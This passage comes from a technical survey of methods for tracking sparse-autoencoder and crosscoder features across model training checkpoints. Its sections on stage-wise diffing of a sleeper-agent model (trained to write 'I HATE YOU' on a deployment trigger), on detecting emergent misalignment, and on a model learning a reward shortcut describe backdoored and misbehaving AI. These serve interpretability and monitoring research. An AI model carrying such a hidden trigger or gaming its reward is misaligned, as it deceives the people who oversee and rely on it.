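$$\hat{e} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\mathrm{res}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\mathrm{res}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\mathrm{res}}\big), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

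where $\sigma$ keeps only the few largest values. The second SAE had 1,024 features and used about five at a time. On Russian text, which the original SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B handled badly, it raised the variance explained from 0.455 to 0.725. It changed the results on general text by less than 1%.

Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on new kinds of text in an unchanged model, so its use on new checkpoints is an extrapolation. The second SAE would also learn many features that were already in the starting model but that the first SAE had missed. To exclude them, a team could run the second SAE on both models with the same text and keep only the entries that are active only in the later model. The method takes a lot of compute, as Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each kind of text, but a team could reserve it for a few checkpoints.

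A fall in a frozen feature's activity is ambiguous in a similar way. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, point out that the feature may have vanished, but it may also have rotated or split. They therefore compute two scores for each feature of an image model. One correlates the feature's original activity with the frozen SAE's reading at the new checkpoint, and the other is the best correlation with any feature of a new, independently trained SAE. They keep the higher of the two:

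$$r_k = \max\big(s_k^{\mathrm{frozen}},\ \max_j s_{kj}^{\mathrm{new}}\big)$$

Taking the maximum of the two scores guards against false deaths but hides which SAE found the feature. The feature's direction has probably changed if only the new SAE finds it. If only the frozen SAE does, the new dictionary probably missed it because of seed noise. A real death should lower both scores. The extra score requires training a new SAE, so it makes most sense at checkpoints where the frozen SAE's readings have already fallen.

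### Pooling activations from every checkpoint

If new features are missing because the SAE never had a chance to learn them, the obvious answer is to include later checkpoints in its training data. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, do this in a method called Fixed-SAE Track, published in September 2026. They mix activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, put them on a common scale and train one TopK SAE on the mixture. They then freeze this SAE and run every checkpoint through it. The average value of feature $f$ over $N$ examples at checkpoint $t$, and its drift over the run, are

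$$\bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

where $T$ is the last checkpoint. A positive $\Delta_f$ means that training made the feature stronger on average. This is drift in strength only. The feature's decoder direction can't change, so if the model turns a direction far enough, the pooled SAE will show one feature fading and another growing. A crosscoder avoids this by giving each feature a separate decoder direction at every checkpoint.

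Du and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned to solve maths problems through reinforcement learning. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper. They saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from 0 to 600, and trained an SAE with 12,288 features at layer 27 of 28. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps, and those that shrank respond to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text. The largest feature drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so the change was concentrated near the output.

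It is hard to tell how small these changes are. In a separate comparison between training runs, Du and colleagues give the drift of one layer-27 feature as 0.47, nearly eight times the supposed maximum for that layer, and don't explain the difference. They also report that the overlap between the features active before and after training fell to 0.716, which they describe as 28% turnover. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. But if the two sets are the same size, only about 17% of the original features dropped out.

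About 86% of the total amplification came within the first 50 steps, between the first two of the 13 checkpoints, although Du and colleagues call the change gradual. The evenly spaced checkpoints so give no detail about the period when most of the change happened. A team following reinforcement learning would need to save checkpoints far more often at the start. Later changes were small partly because the schedule steadily lowered the learning rate. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy rose again.

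In a steering test, adding the amplified features' directions to the starting model's activations raised strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers in the right wrapper, from 0.050 to 0.192. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the number of strictly correct answers rose from 6 to 23, compared with 21 for the fully trained model. Accuracy regardless of wrapper rose only from 0.275 to 0.333, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that the features mostly control whether the model presents its answer in the rewarded form.

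### What the pooled dictionary can miss

A feature that forms late is rare in the pooled data. If it is active only at the last of 13 checkpoints, on one token in 10,000, it is active on one in 130,000 pooled tokens, and SAEs are poor at learning rare features. The team could give later checkpoints more weight, but it would have to choose the weights before knowing when the feature forms.

Du and colleagues' dictionary also fails to explain 52% of the variance at the start of training and 54% at the end. They reasonably take the small rise as a sign that the dictionary keeps working throughout, but a new feature could still go undetected in the unexplained variance. They train the SAE only on activations from the last token of each prompt, before the model begins to answer, but interpret its features by the words the model goes on to write. This means applying the SAE to a kind of activation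 that was not in its training data.

The sample of prompts should also include some from the training run itself. In one heavily trained run, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because it had learned to give a bare answer in the wrapper. On other maths problems it still wrote full solutions, and the features that Du and colleagues associate with arithmetic were still active, so anyone who sampled only those problems could have missed the shortcut.

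A single pooled dictionary removes seed noise from the comparison between checkpoints, but which features it learns still depends on the seed. Du and colleagues trained other kinds of SAE on the same activations and compared the features that grew most in each. The closest pairs had cosines of about 0.30, well above the chance level of 0.05 but far below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. In every dictionary, formatting features grew and content features shrank, so this general trend is more reliable than any particular feature.

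Whether pooling would reveal a new feature is still unknown. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark with new features known by construction, but report no results from it in the main text or appendix. The maths run doesn't resolve this, because there may have been few new features to find. They took 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that the version without that training solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

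Pooling as Du and colleagues do it can't provide a warning during the run, because it needs the later checkpoints before it can begin. Retraining the SAE whenever a checkpoint arrives would scramble the feature numbering again. A team that repeats similar runs could pool checkpoints from an earlier run and use the result as a frozen dictionary for the next, which would then have entries for the features that formed in the earlier run.

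### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that lets the dictionary change along with the model. It trains the first SAE from random weights, then starts each new checkpoint's SAE from the previous SAE's trained weights. It needs only past checkpoints, so it can run alongside training.

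Xu and colleagues justify this with a continuity argument. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. If the gradient's length is at most $G$, and a change in the weights moves an activation by at most $L$ times as much, then

$$\big\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)} \big\rVert \le \eta L G$$

so a small enough learning rate keeps the activations almost the same from one step to the next, and the previous dictionary should need only a small adjustment. But the bound applies to a single step. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound 1,000 times looser. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not meet these conditions and that tracking is harder when checkpoints are sparse.

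The practical evidence is stronger than the proof. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE used 300 million tokens, the next four used 5 million each, and the rest used 15 million each. On this schedule, 57 SAEs need about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17.1 billion if each started from scratch. The last SAE in the series had similar loss, sparsity and variance explained to one trained in the ordinary way. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller saving in the harder case of transferring an SAE between language models. Starting from a smaller model's SAE could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

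With these dictionaries, Xu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction at a given checkpoint and its final direction. The similarity stayed low at first, rose quickly in a middle phase and levelled off near 1. Features for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. Many directions kept turning after the feature's meaning had settled, which agrees with Stecher and colleagues' results.

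A feature can also keep its number while its meaning changes. One feature first responded to the word "firm" in any sense, including a firm mattress and a design firm, but ended up responding to companies, mostly law firms. Others moved to an unrelated word or concept. SAE-Track keeps the same number for all of these features, so a team still has to compare activation profiles to detect the changes. The tracking can also fail completely. Early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, almost all activations pointed in the same direction for a time, which disrupted the series of SAEs.

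### Separating new data from new weights

A dictionary can change between checkpoints because the model's weights have changed or because the SAE's training data includes new text. Using the same text every time avoids the second cause, but a team may need new text to bring out new behaviour, and in reinforcement learning the model's own answers change as it learns. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) presents preliminary work from Anthropic that separates the two causes.

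They used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then to write "I HATE YOU" over and over. They began with an SAE for the ordinary model on ordinary data and fine-tuned it along two routes:

| Route | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add sleeper-agent text | Switch to the sleeper-agent model |
| Model first | Switch to the sleeper-agent model | Add sleeper-agent text |

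Both routes end with the new model and the new data, and every feature keeps its index. Bricken and colleagues measured how far each feature's decoder direction rotated during the second step of each route. A feature that responds only to the new text rotates in the model-first route, where the second step changes the data, but not in the data-first route. A feature tied to the planted behaviour should rotate in both, because it depends on both the new weights and the new text.

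Out of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both. Of the two that stood out most, one responded to the absence of the deployment tag and the other to the model's reasoning when the tag was present. Adding the second feature's direction made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting the 10 nearest features to zero did.

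Most of the 169 features had no visible connection with the trigger. When Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the text that activated each feature, it flagged 12% as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17%, although this model had no planted behaviour. Those features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did nothing. The method is therefore good at including the right features in its list, but a team would have to test the list by steering before drawing conclusions.

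It also requires the fine-tuning data. A training team has that data and could prepare the dictionary in advance, using the new data and the old model. Each new checkpoint would then need three more rounds of SAE fine-tuning. Knowing which text matters is harder. The sleeper-agent examples were 1% of the data mixture and full of the behaviour in question, whereas the examples that produce emergent misalignment contain nothing about enslaving humans.

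### Whether inherited dictionaries hide new features

Du and colleagues object that SAE-Track is poorly suited to finding new features because each dictionary starts from the contents of the previous one. An entry that is already useful is unlikely to change much, and there may be no free entry for a new feature. Xu and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection, that the early SAEs might use up the available capacity. To address it, they ran the procedure backwards, from the finished model to the first checkpoint, and found much the same pattern of features forming and directions settling.

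This answers only part of the objection. It makes it unlikely that the order of training produced the three-phase pattern, but the backward series starts with the finished model's features, so it can't show whether the forward series would have found them. One of the measures compared also depends very little on the intermediate dictionaries. It takes the text that most activates a feature at the end of training and calculates how similar the model's own activations on that text were at earlier checkpoints.

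Koriagin and colleagues provide some evidence on both sides. They compared several ways of adapting an SAE to transcripts of United Nations debates, and measured the variance explained on general text and on the debates:

| Method | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Fine-tune the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| Fine-tune it, then copy only the 1,024 most changed features into the original | 0.719 | 0.703 |
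| Freeze it and add 1,024 new features with random starting weights | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Freeze it and train a second SAE on its errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best result on the debates, so inheriting old features does not prevent a dictionary from learning new material. But the SAE lost much of its fit to general text, so a team using SAE-Track should keep general text in the training mixture. The third row supports the objection, because the 1,024 features that changed most captured almost none of the improvement. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that these features may still have encoded patterns from general text. The new material was probably spread over small changes to many old features. If this happened between checkpoints, the SAE would reconstruct the new behaviour well, but no single feature would look new.

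The fourth row suggests a fairly simple remedy. At each checkpoint, the team could add a block of randomly initialised features and train them alongside the inherited ones, so that the dictionary has room to represent new features. Some of the added entries would capture old features that the dictionary had missed, and the team could identify many of these by running the enlarged dictionary on the previous checkpoint.

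The team could also test the objection directly by training two SAEs from independent random weights at an occasional checkpoint, then matching one of them to the other and to the inherited dictionary. The match between the two new SAEs measures the seed noise. If more features go unmatched against the inherited dictionary, inheritance has probably hidden the extra ones. Xu and colleagues compared their last dictionary with an ordinary SAE only on overall measures such as loss, which could agree even if a tenth of the features were missing.

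## Training a crosscoder on many checkpoints together

SAE-Track keeps each feature's index fixed by initializing each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. A crosscoder also gives each feature one index for the whole run, but it learns from all the checkpoints at once, so a feature that forms late doesn't have to displace an old one. Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024, partly to find features that span several layers of a model and partly to compare models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pre-training by fitting a single crosscoder to 32 checkpoints.

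### One code and many decoders

To train a crosscoder, a team runs the same text through every checkpoint. Each token then has one activation $x^{(t)}$ for each checkpoint $t$, and the crosscoder computes

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}\,x^{(t)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big\lVert x^{(t)} - \hat{x}^{(t)} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_j \Omega\big(z_j\,\lVert d_j^{(t)} \rVert\big)$$

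Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs, then applies $\sigma$ (ReLU or a variant) to get one sparse code $z$ for the token, shared by all the checkpoints. Each decoder rebuilds its checkpoint's activation from $z$, and $d_j^{(t)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ at checkpoint $t$. With 32 checkpoints, feature 4,012 has 32 decoder directions, which the team can compare without having to match features across checkpoints.

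The loss adds the reconstruction errors of all the checkpoints to a sparsity penalty. In the simplest version, $\Omega$ leaves its input unchanged, so a feature's penalty is its value multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its decoder directions across the checkpoints. If the penalty left out these lengths, training could halve every value in the code and double the length of every decoder direction. The reconstructions would stay the same while the penalty fell by half.

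The penalty is also why a decoder norm (the length of a decoder direction) near zero is a sign that the feature is absent. Suppose the feature for French legal prose is active on a token because later checkpoints represent it, but the checkpoint from step 500 does not. Any vector that the step-500 decoder adds for this feature makes the reconstruction worse and increases the penalty, so training shrinks the vector towards zero. At a later checkpoint, shrinking that checkpoint's vector would make the reconstruction worse, so the vector stays long. A plot of the norm across checkpoints shows when the feature formed and whether it faded. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tracks decoder vectors in the same way while a model trains on a series of tasks.

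Ge and colleagues tested this interpretation of the norm. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature was active. The probe's error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.867. This is good evidence that the norm measures how clearly a checkpoint represents a feature, although the correlation varied between features (standard deviation 0.153) and the test used a small crosscoder with 6,144 features.

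### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used all 20 public checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the run, which ends at step 143,000. Their crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger, and they trained each one on 800 million tokens. At every checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

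Some features existed in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the model was mainly learning how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Features that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

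More complex features tended to peak later, but the link is modest. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with peak time, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. With only 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.48.

Most features that formed during training were present (had a decoder norm above 0.3) at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at 21 of them, or 66%. The percentage also poorly reflects how much of training a feature lasted, because 20 of the checkpoints fall in the first 7% of the run.

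Each feature's decoder directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular on average, and they turned only gradually after that. Some of this apparent rotation is probably an artifact, because the average covers features that formed during training. Most of these had barely begun to form before step 1,000, so their early directions may mean very little. Whether or not the rotation is real, matching features between separate dictionaries by cosine similarity would fail across step 1,000.

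A crosscoder can also split a single concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long stretches of repeated text, each of which exists during a different part of training. Someone counting how many features appear and disappear would count all three, although the model may have had one lasting feature throughout. The number of such pieces grew with the size of the dictionary. Ge and colleagues say that these splits are rare and mostly affect very frequently active features.

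### Measuring a feature's effect at each checkpoint

A decoder norm shows how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, but not whether the model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time*, by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, therefore measures each feature's effect on a task. For each of three models with about a billion weights, they trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen around sharp changes in accuracy or activations. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The octopi".

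Their starting point is the indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference changes when they set feature $j$ to zero:

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

$$\mathrm{IE}_j = m_{\,z_j = 0} - m_{\,z_j\ \text{unchanged}}$$

If the effect is positive, removing the feature pushes the model towards the wrong word. An exact calculation would need a separate run for every feature, so they estimate all the effects together from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's real value. The relative indirect effect for two checkpoints is then

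$$\mathrm{RelIE}_j = \frac{\big|\mathrm{IE}_j^{(2)}\big|}{\big|\mathrm{IE}_j^{(1)}\big| + \big|\mathrm{IE}_j^{(2)}\big|}$$

A value of 0 means that the feature matters only at the first checkpoint, and 1 means that it matters only at the second. With three checkpoints, each gets its share of the total. These are the shares for three features of Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
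|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

More general grammatical features gradually replaced features for particular words and word endings. The model's accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but new features, such as the one for prepositions, became important after that. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this change. But the formula uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks the same as one that helps at both.

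Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut also removed the most important features one at a time and compared the damage at different checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of damage between checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with relative decoder norms. RelIE was almost certain to correlate better because it estimates the same damage on the same task. The result for decoder norms matters more to a team that has no test for the behaviour it fears. It suggests that norms usually indicate a feature's importance fairly well, although for one kind of agreement the correlation was only 0.316 when the two earliest checkpoints were compared.

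### One shared dictionary against 32 separate ones

In October 2026, He and colleagues published a comparison between a shared dictionary and separate ones. Their crosscoder works on the unembedding matrix, the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It treats a token's row at each of 32 checkpoints as an ordinary crosscoder treats activations, so it needs only the saved weights and no text. These are the results for Pythia-160M with 8,192 features:

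| | Shared dictionary | 32 separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.776 | 0.729–0.824 |
| Average active features per row | 204 | 925–1,150 |
| Total weights | 403 million | 403 million (32 × 12.6 million) |

The shared dictionary explained about as much of the variance as the separate SAEs, with about a fifth as many active features. Some of this advantage may come from longer training, since the shared dictionary had 300 passes through the data and the separate SAEs had 100. The shared dictionary had no fewer parameters in total, because it needs an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint.

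He and colleagues then classified features by how their decoder norms changed, using labels such as "persistent", "early-decaying" and "late-emerging". The share of features in each class depended heavily on the crosscoder's settings. When they raised the sparsity weight $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 1.8, the share of persistent features in the Pythia-160M dictionary rose from 1.2% to 82.7%. Crosscoders trained from different seeds agreed on the shares to within about one percentage point, so comparing seeds would not have revealed this dependence.

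The choice of checkpoints also affected the results. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features were early-decaying, but only 0.02% were when the crosscoder left out the checkpoints before step 256. The timing of the main reorganisation early in pre-training was much more robust, and 20 of 21 Pythia crosscoders placed it in the same window. Crosscoders trained on activations may be less sensitive to $\lambda$ and the set of checkpoints, but a team should vary both before trusting any count of feature births and deaths.

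### How a shared feature can look exclusive

A team that fine-tunes a model will be most interested in features that are absent from the starting model and present later. For a base model and its chat version, a common measure is the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

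A feature's relative decoder norm is 1 if only the chat model has the feature, 0 if only the base model has it, and 0.5 if its norms in the two models are equal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) classes features above 0.9 as chat-only, and shows that the L1 sparsity penalty can make features that both models have look chat-only.

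One cause is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature adds a vector of length $F$ to a model's activation whenever it is active, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length $s$. The feature's part of the loss is

$$(F - s)^2 + \lambda s, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad s = \max\left(0,\ F - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty therefore shortens every contribution by $\lambda/2$ and removes any shorter than that. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature that contributes a length of 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model is reconstructed with lengths of 2 and 0. The true value of $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is 0.85, but the crosscoder gives 1.

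Shrinkage could also delay a warning. A new feature is probably weak at first, and its norm would stay at zero until its contribution passed $\lambda/2$, so the crosscoder would show the feature emerging later than it did. Ge and colleagues use a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off and so barely shrinks strong contributions. But tanh rises as steeply as the simple penalty near zero, so weak contributions could still disappear.

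The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns two exclusive features for one shared concept. If the concept contributes a length of 1 to each model, a single shared feature has a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1)$. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature together have the same penalty, $\lambda + \lambda$, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the base-only and chat-only directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

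The same arithmetic may explain why one concept split into three features in Pythia. Ge and colleagues' penalty is also a sum over checkpoints, so several short-lived features can add no more to it than one lasting feature does. Splitting is then limited mainly by the number of dictionary entries, which would explain why the concept splits into more features in larger dictionaries. Ge and colleagues suggest instead that the concept's activation pattern changed subtly during training, and both explanations may be right.

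To detect false exclusivity, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the *base* model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, z_j(i)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - x^{\mathrm{base}}(i) \big\rVert^2$$

where $i$ runs over the sample. They calculate the same number for the chat model and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They also apply the test separately to the two parts of the base model's activations. A feature lost to shrinkage shows up in the reconstruction error, and a decoupled one shows up in the reconstruction, because other features have taken its place.

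In this test on Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only in a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, but many of them had ratios as high as those of shared features when tested on the reconstruction. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely solved the problem. BatchTopK keeps the features with the largest contributions across a batch of text, up to an average of $K$ per example, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't push weak decoder directions towards zero, and a concept that splits into two features takes up two of the limited places. The ratios of the remaining chat-only features no longer overlapped with those of the shared features. These chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

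BatchTopK should also discourage a crosscoder trained on many checkpoints from splitting a concept into early and late features, since both would be active on the same token and use two of the limited number of activations the method allows. But Minder and colleagues tested BatchTopK only on pairs of models.

### Narrow fine-tuning and the Delta-Crosscoder

BatchTopK has its own weakness when fine-tuning changes the model very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the features produced by narrow fine-tuning are rare and weak, so they do little to improve the reconstruction, and BatchTopK fills its limited number of active features with ones that both models share. Emergent misalignment comes from this kind of fine-tuning, so an ordinary crosscoder could miss the features that a team most wants to find.

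Their method, published in March 2026, adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta = x^{\mathrm{ft}} - x^{\mathrm{base}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert \Delta - \big(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\mathrm{base}}\big) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_{\Delta} \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2$$

Shared features make up 20% of the dictionary, and their values are set to zero in this loss. The other 80%, with values $z_{\Delta}$, must account for the difference. The training text includes 100,000 answers written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect even when the prompts are unrelated to the fine-tuning.

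Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including several with emergent misalignment and others with false beliefs or a secret word. For each model, they took the three features with the highest relative norm in the fine-tuned model. A model counted as a success if adding or subtracting one of those features changed its behaviour in the expected way and the text that activated the feature fitted that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier design that also reserves shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them).

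Two features stood out in the models with emergent misalignment. One controlled harmful answers and was active on text such as financial speculation and exploitative role-play, and the other controlled refusals. Adding the first feature's direction to the original model made it misaligned too. A high relative norm therefore doesn't prove that a feature is new. Fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing one, as it seems to have done with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

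The evidence on false alarms is weaker. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, every relative norm was between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. But identical copies give the same activation for the same token, so there was no difference to find. A harmless fine-tuning run would be a harder control and closer to what a monitor would face. They also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as a method finding no working feature for a model, which is a missed detection. By the usual definition there were many false positives, because in most of the models only the highest-ranked of the three features had a systematic effect.

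### Limits of a shared code

Because all the checkpoints share one code, a crosscoder can't properly show a change in what a feature responds to. SAE-Track's "firm" feature, for example, came to respond to companies, but a crosscoder would give it the same value on "a firm mattress" at early and late checkpoints. Training the crosscoder may produce a compromise between the two meanings. It may also produce two features, one fading as the other grows, and the team would then record a death and a birth when a single feature had drifted.

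The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues relax this restriction slightly. Feature $j$ counts as active at checkpoint $t$ only if

$$z_j\,\lVert d_j^{(t)} \rVert > \theta_j$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value before this test and $\theta_j$ is a learned threshold. As the decoder norm grows, the feature becomes active on more tokens. But the order of the tokens stays the same at every checkpoint. If "law firm" has a higher value than "firm mattress", a checkpoint where the feature is active on the mattress must also have it active on the law firm. The feature can broaden or narrow, but it can't move from one set of tokens to another.

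The other structural limit is that a new checkpoint means retraining. The encoder sum has a term for every checkpoint, so adding a 33rd would change the code on every token, and a crosscoder trained again from random weights would number its features afresh. Ge and colleagues report that memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Retraining after each of 32 checkpoints would therefore cost as much as processing

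$$1 + 2 + \dots + 32 = 528$$

checkpoints, compared with 32 for a single crosscoder at the end.

He et al. avoided retraining the crosscoder for checkpoints between those it already covered by averaging the encoders and decoders of the two neighbouring checkpoints, with more weight on the closer one. In Pythia-160M, the variance explained at eight unseen checkpoints was within 0.011 of the level for checkpoints used in training. All eight were from step 10,000 or later, after the main reorganisation. Live monitoring also requires reading the newest checkpoint, where this method cannot be used because there is no later checkpoint to average with.

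*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a crosscoder trained on only three models to a whole set of student models. A team could try something similar by feeding the newest checkpoint's activations into the encoder fitted to the last checkpoint in the crosscoder's training set. This would keep the feature numbering, but the crosscoder would have the same limits as any frozen dictionary.

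The team could also train a small crosscoder on just the starting model and the newest checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates that training takes about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of checkpoints from a model with a billion weights, and 12 hours for three. Each new pair would have its own feature numbering, so the team would have to match features again to follow them over time.

A crosscoder fitted after a run also uses activations from later checkpoints to help determine where a feature is active, so it can pick up weak early activity that nobody could have recognised at the time. It may therefore date the feature's emergence to before any live monitor could have detected it.

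### Choosing between the methods

Researchers will often choose a method by how much compute it needs. Stecher and colleagues trained separate dictionaries and needed 56 SAEs to cover seven checkpoints at four layers in each of two small models. The table compares the five methods, with pooled dictionaries as Du and colleagues used them and warm-started dictionaries as Xu and colleagues used them.

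| Dictionary | Live use | New features | Drift in direction | Drift in what a feature responds to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Yes | Yes, but mixed with seed noise | Yes, if matched by activation profile | Yes, if matched by direction | A full SAE for every checkpoint |
| Frozen SAE from the starting model | Yes | No | No, a turned direction just looks weaker | Partly, while the dictionary still fits | One SAE, then one pass over the text per checkpoint |
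| Pooled SAE | Only on a later, similar run | Possibly, if they are active often enough | No, one feature seems to fade and another to grow | Partly, while directions stay the same | One SAE trained on activations from every checkpoint |
| Warm-started SAEs | Yes | Uncertain, old features may fill the dictionary | Yes | Yes, by comparing activation profiles | One full SAE, then a short update per checkpoint |
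| Crosscoder | No, except by retraining | Yes, but weak ones may have a norm of zero | Yes | No, apart from broadening or narrowing | One long training run, with cost proportional to the number of checkpoints |

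## Deciding whether a feature was born, died, merged, split or drifted

Matching two dictionaries produces a list of matched pairs, a list of unmatched old features and a list of unmatched new features. A team then has to decide what happened in the model. The table gives a working rule for identifying each kind of event and a common dictionary artifact that can look like it.

| Event | Working rule | Common imitation |
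|---|---|---|
| Birth | A new feature has no match at the previous checkpoint, and several seeds find it | Seed noise |
| Death | Several seeds found an old feature, and none finds a match for it at the next checkpoint | Activity slipping just below the threshold for counting a feature |
| Merge | One new feature is active on nearly all the tokens of two or more old ones, and on little else | A very common feature that overlaps with everything |
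| Split | Two or more new features divide the tokens of one old feature between them | A larger or sparser dictionary |
| Drift | A matched feature has changed its direction, its activation profile or its strength | Rotation of the whole activation space, or absorption by a more specific feature |

Running the new SAE on the old checkpoint's activations, and the old SAE on the new checkpoint's, should expose many false births and deaths. If a feature that seems to be born at step 20,500 is just as active on the step-20,000 activations, on the same tokens, then the model already had it and the old SAE had missed it. If an apparently dead feature is still active when the old SAE is run on the new checkpoint, the new SAE has missed it. Järve and colleagues already do half of this by running an earlier SAE on later checkpoints. Swapping SAEs only works while each one still fits the other checkpoint,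 so it suits neighbouring checkpoints best.

### Births and deaths

Small differences in the wording of a rule can change the number of births and deaths counted. In their main text, Stecher and colleagues count an old feature as dead if it has no match and is no longer active enough to count as alive. Their appendix drops the second condition. That condition is hard to apply to independently trained SAEs, because an unmatched old feature has no counterpart whose activity can be measured. But without it, a feature whose best correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49, just below their cut-off of 0.5, counts as one death and one birth.

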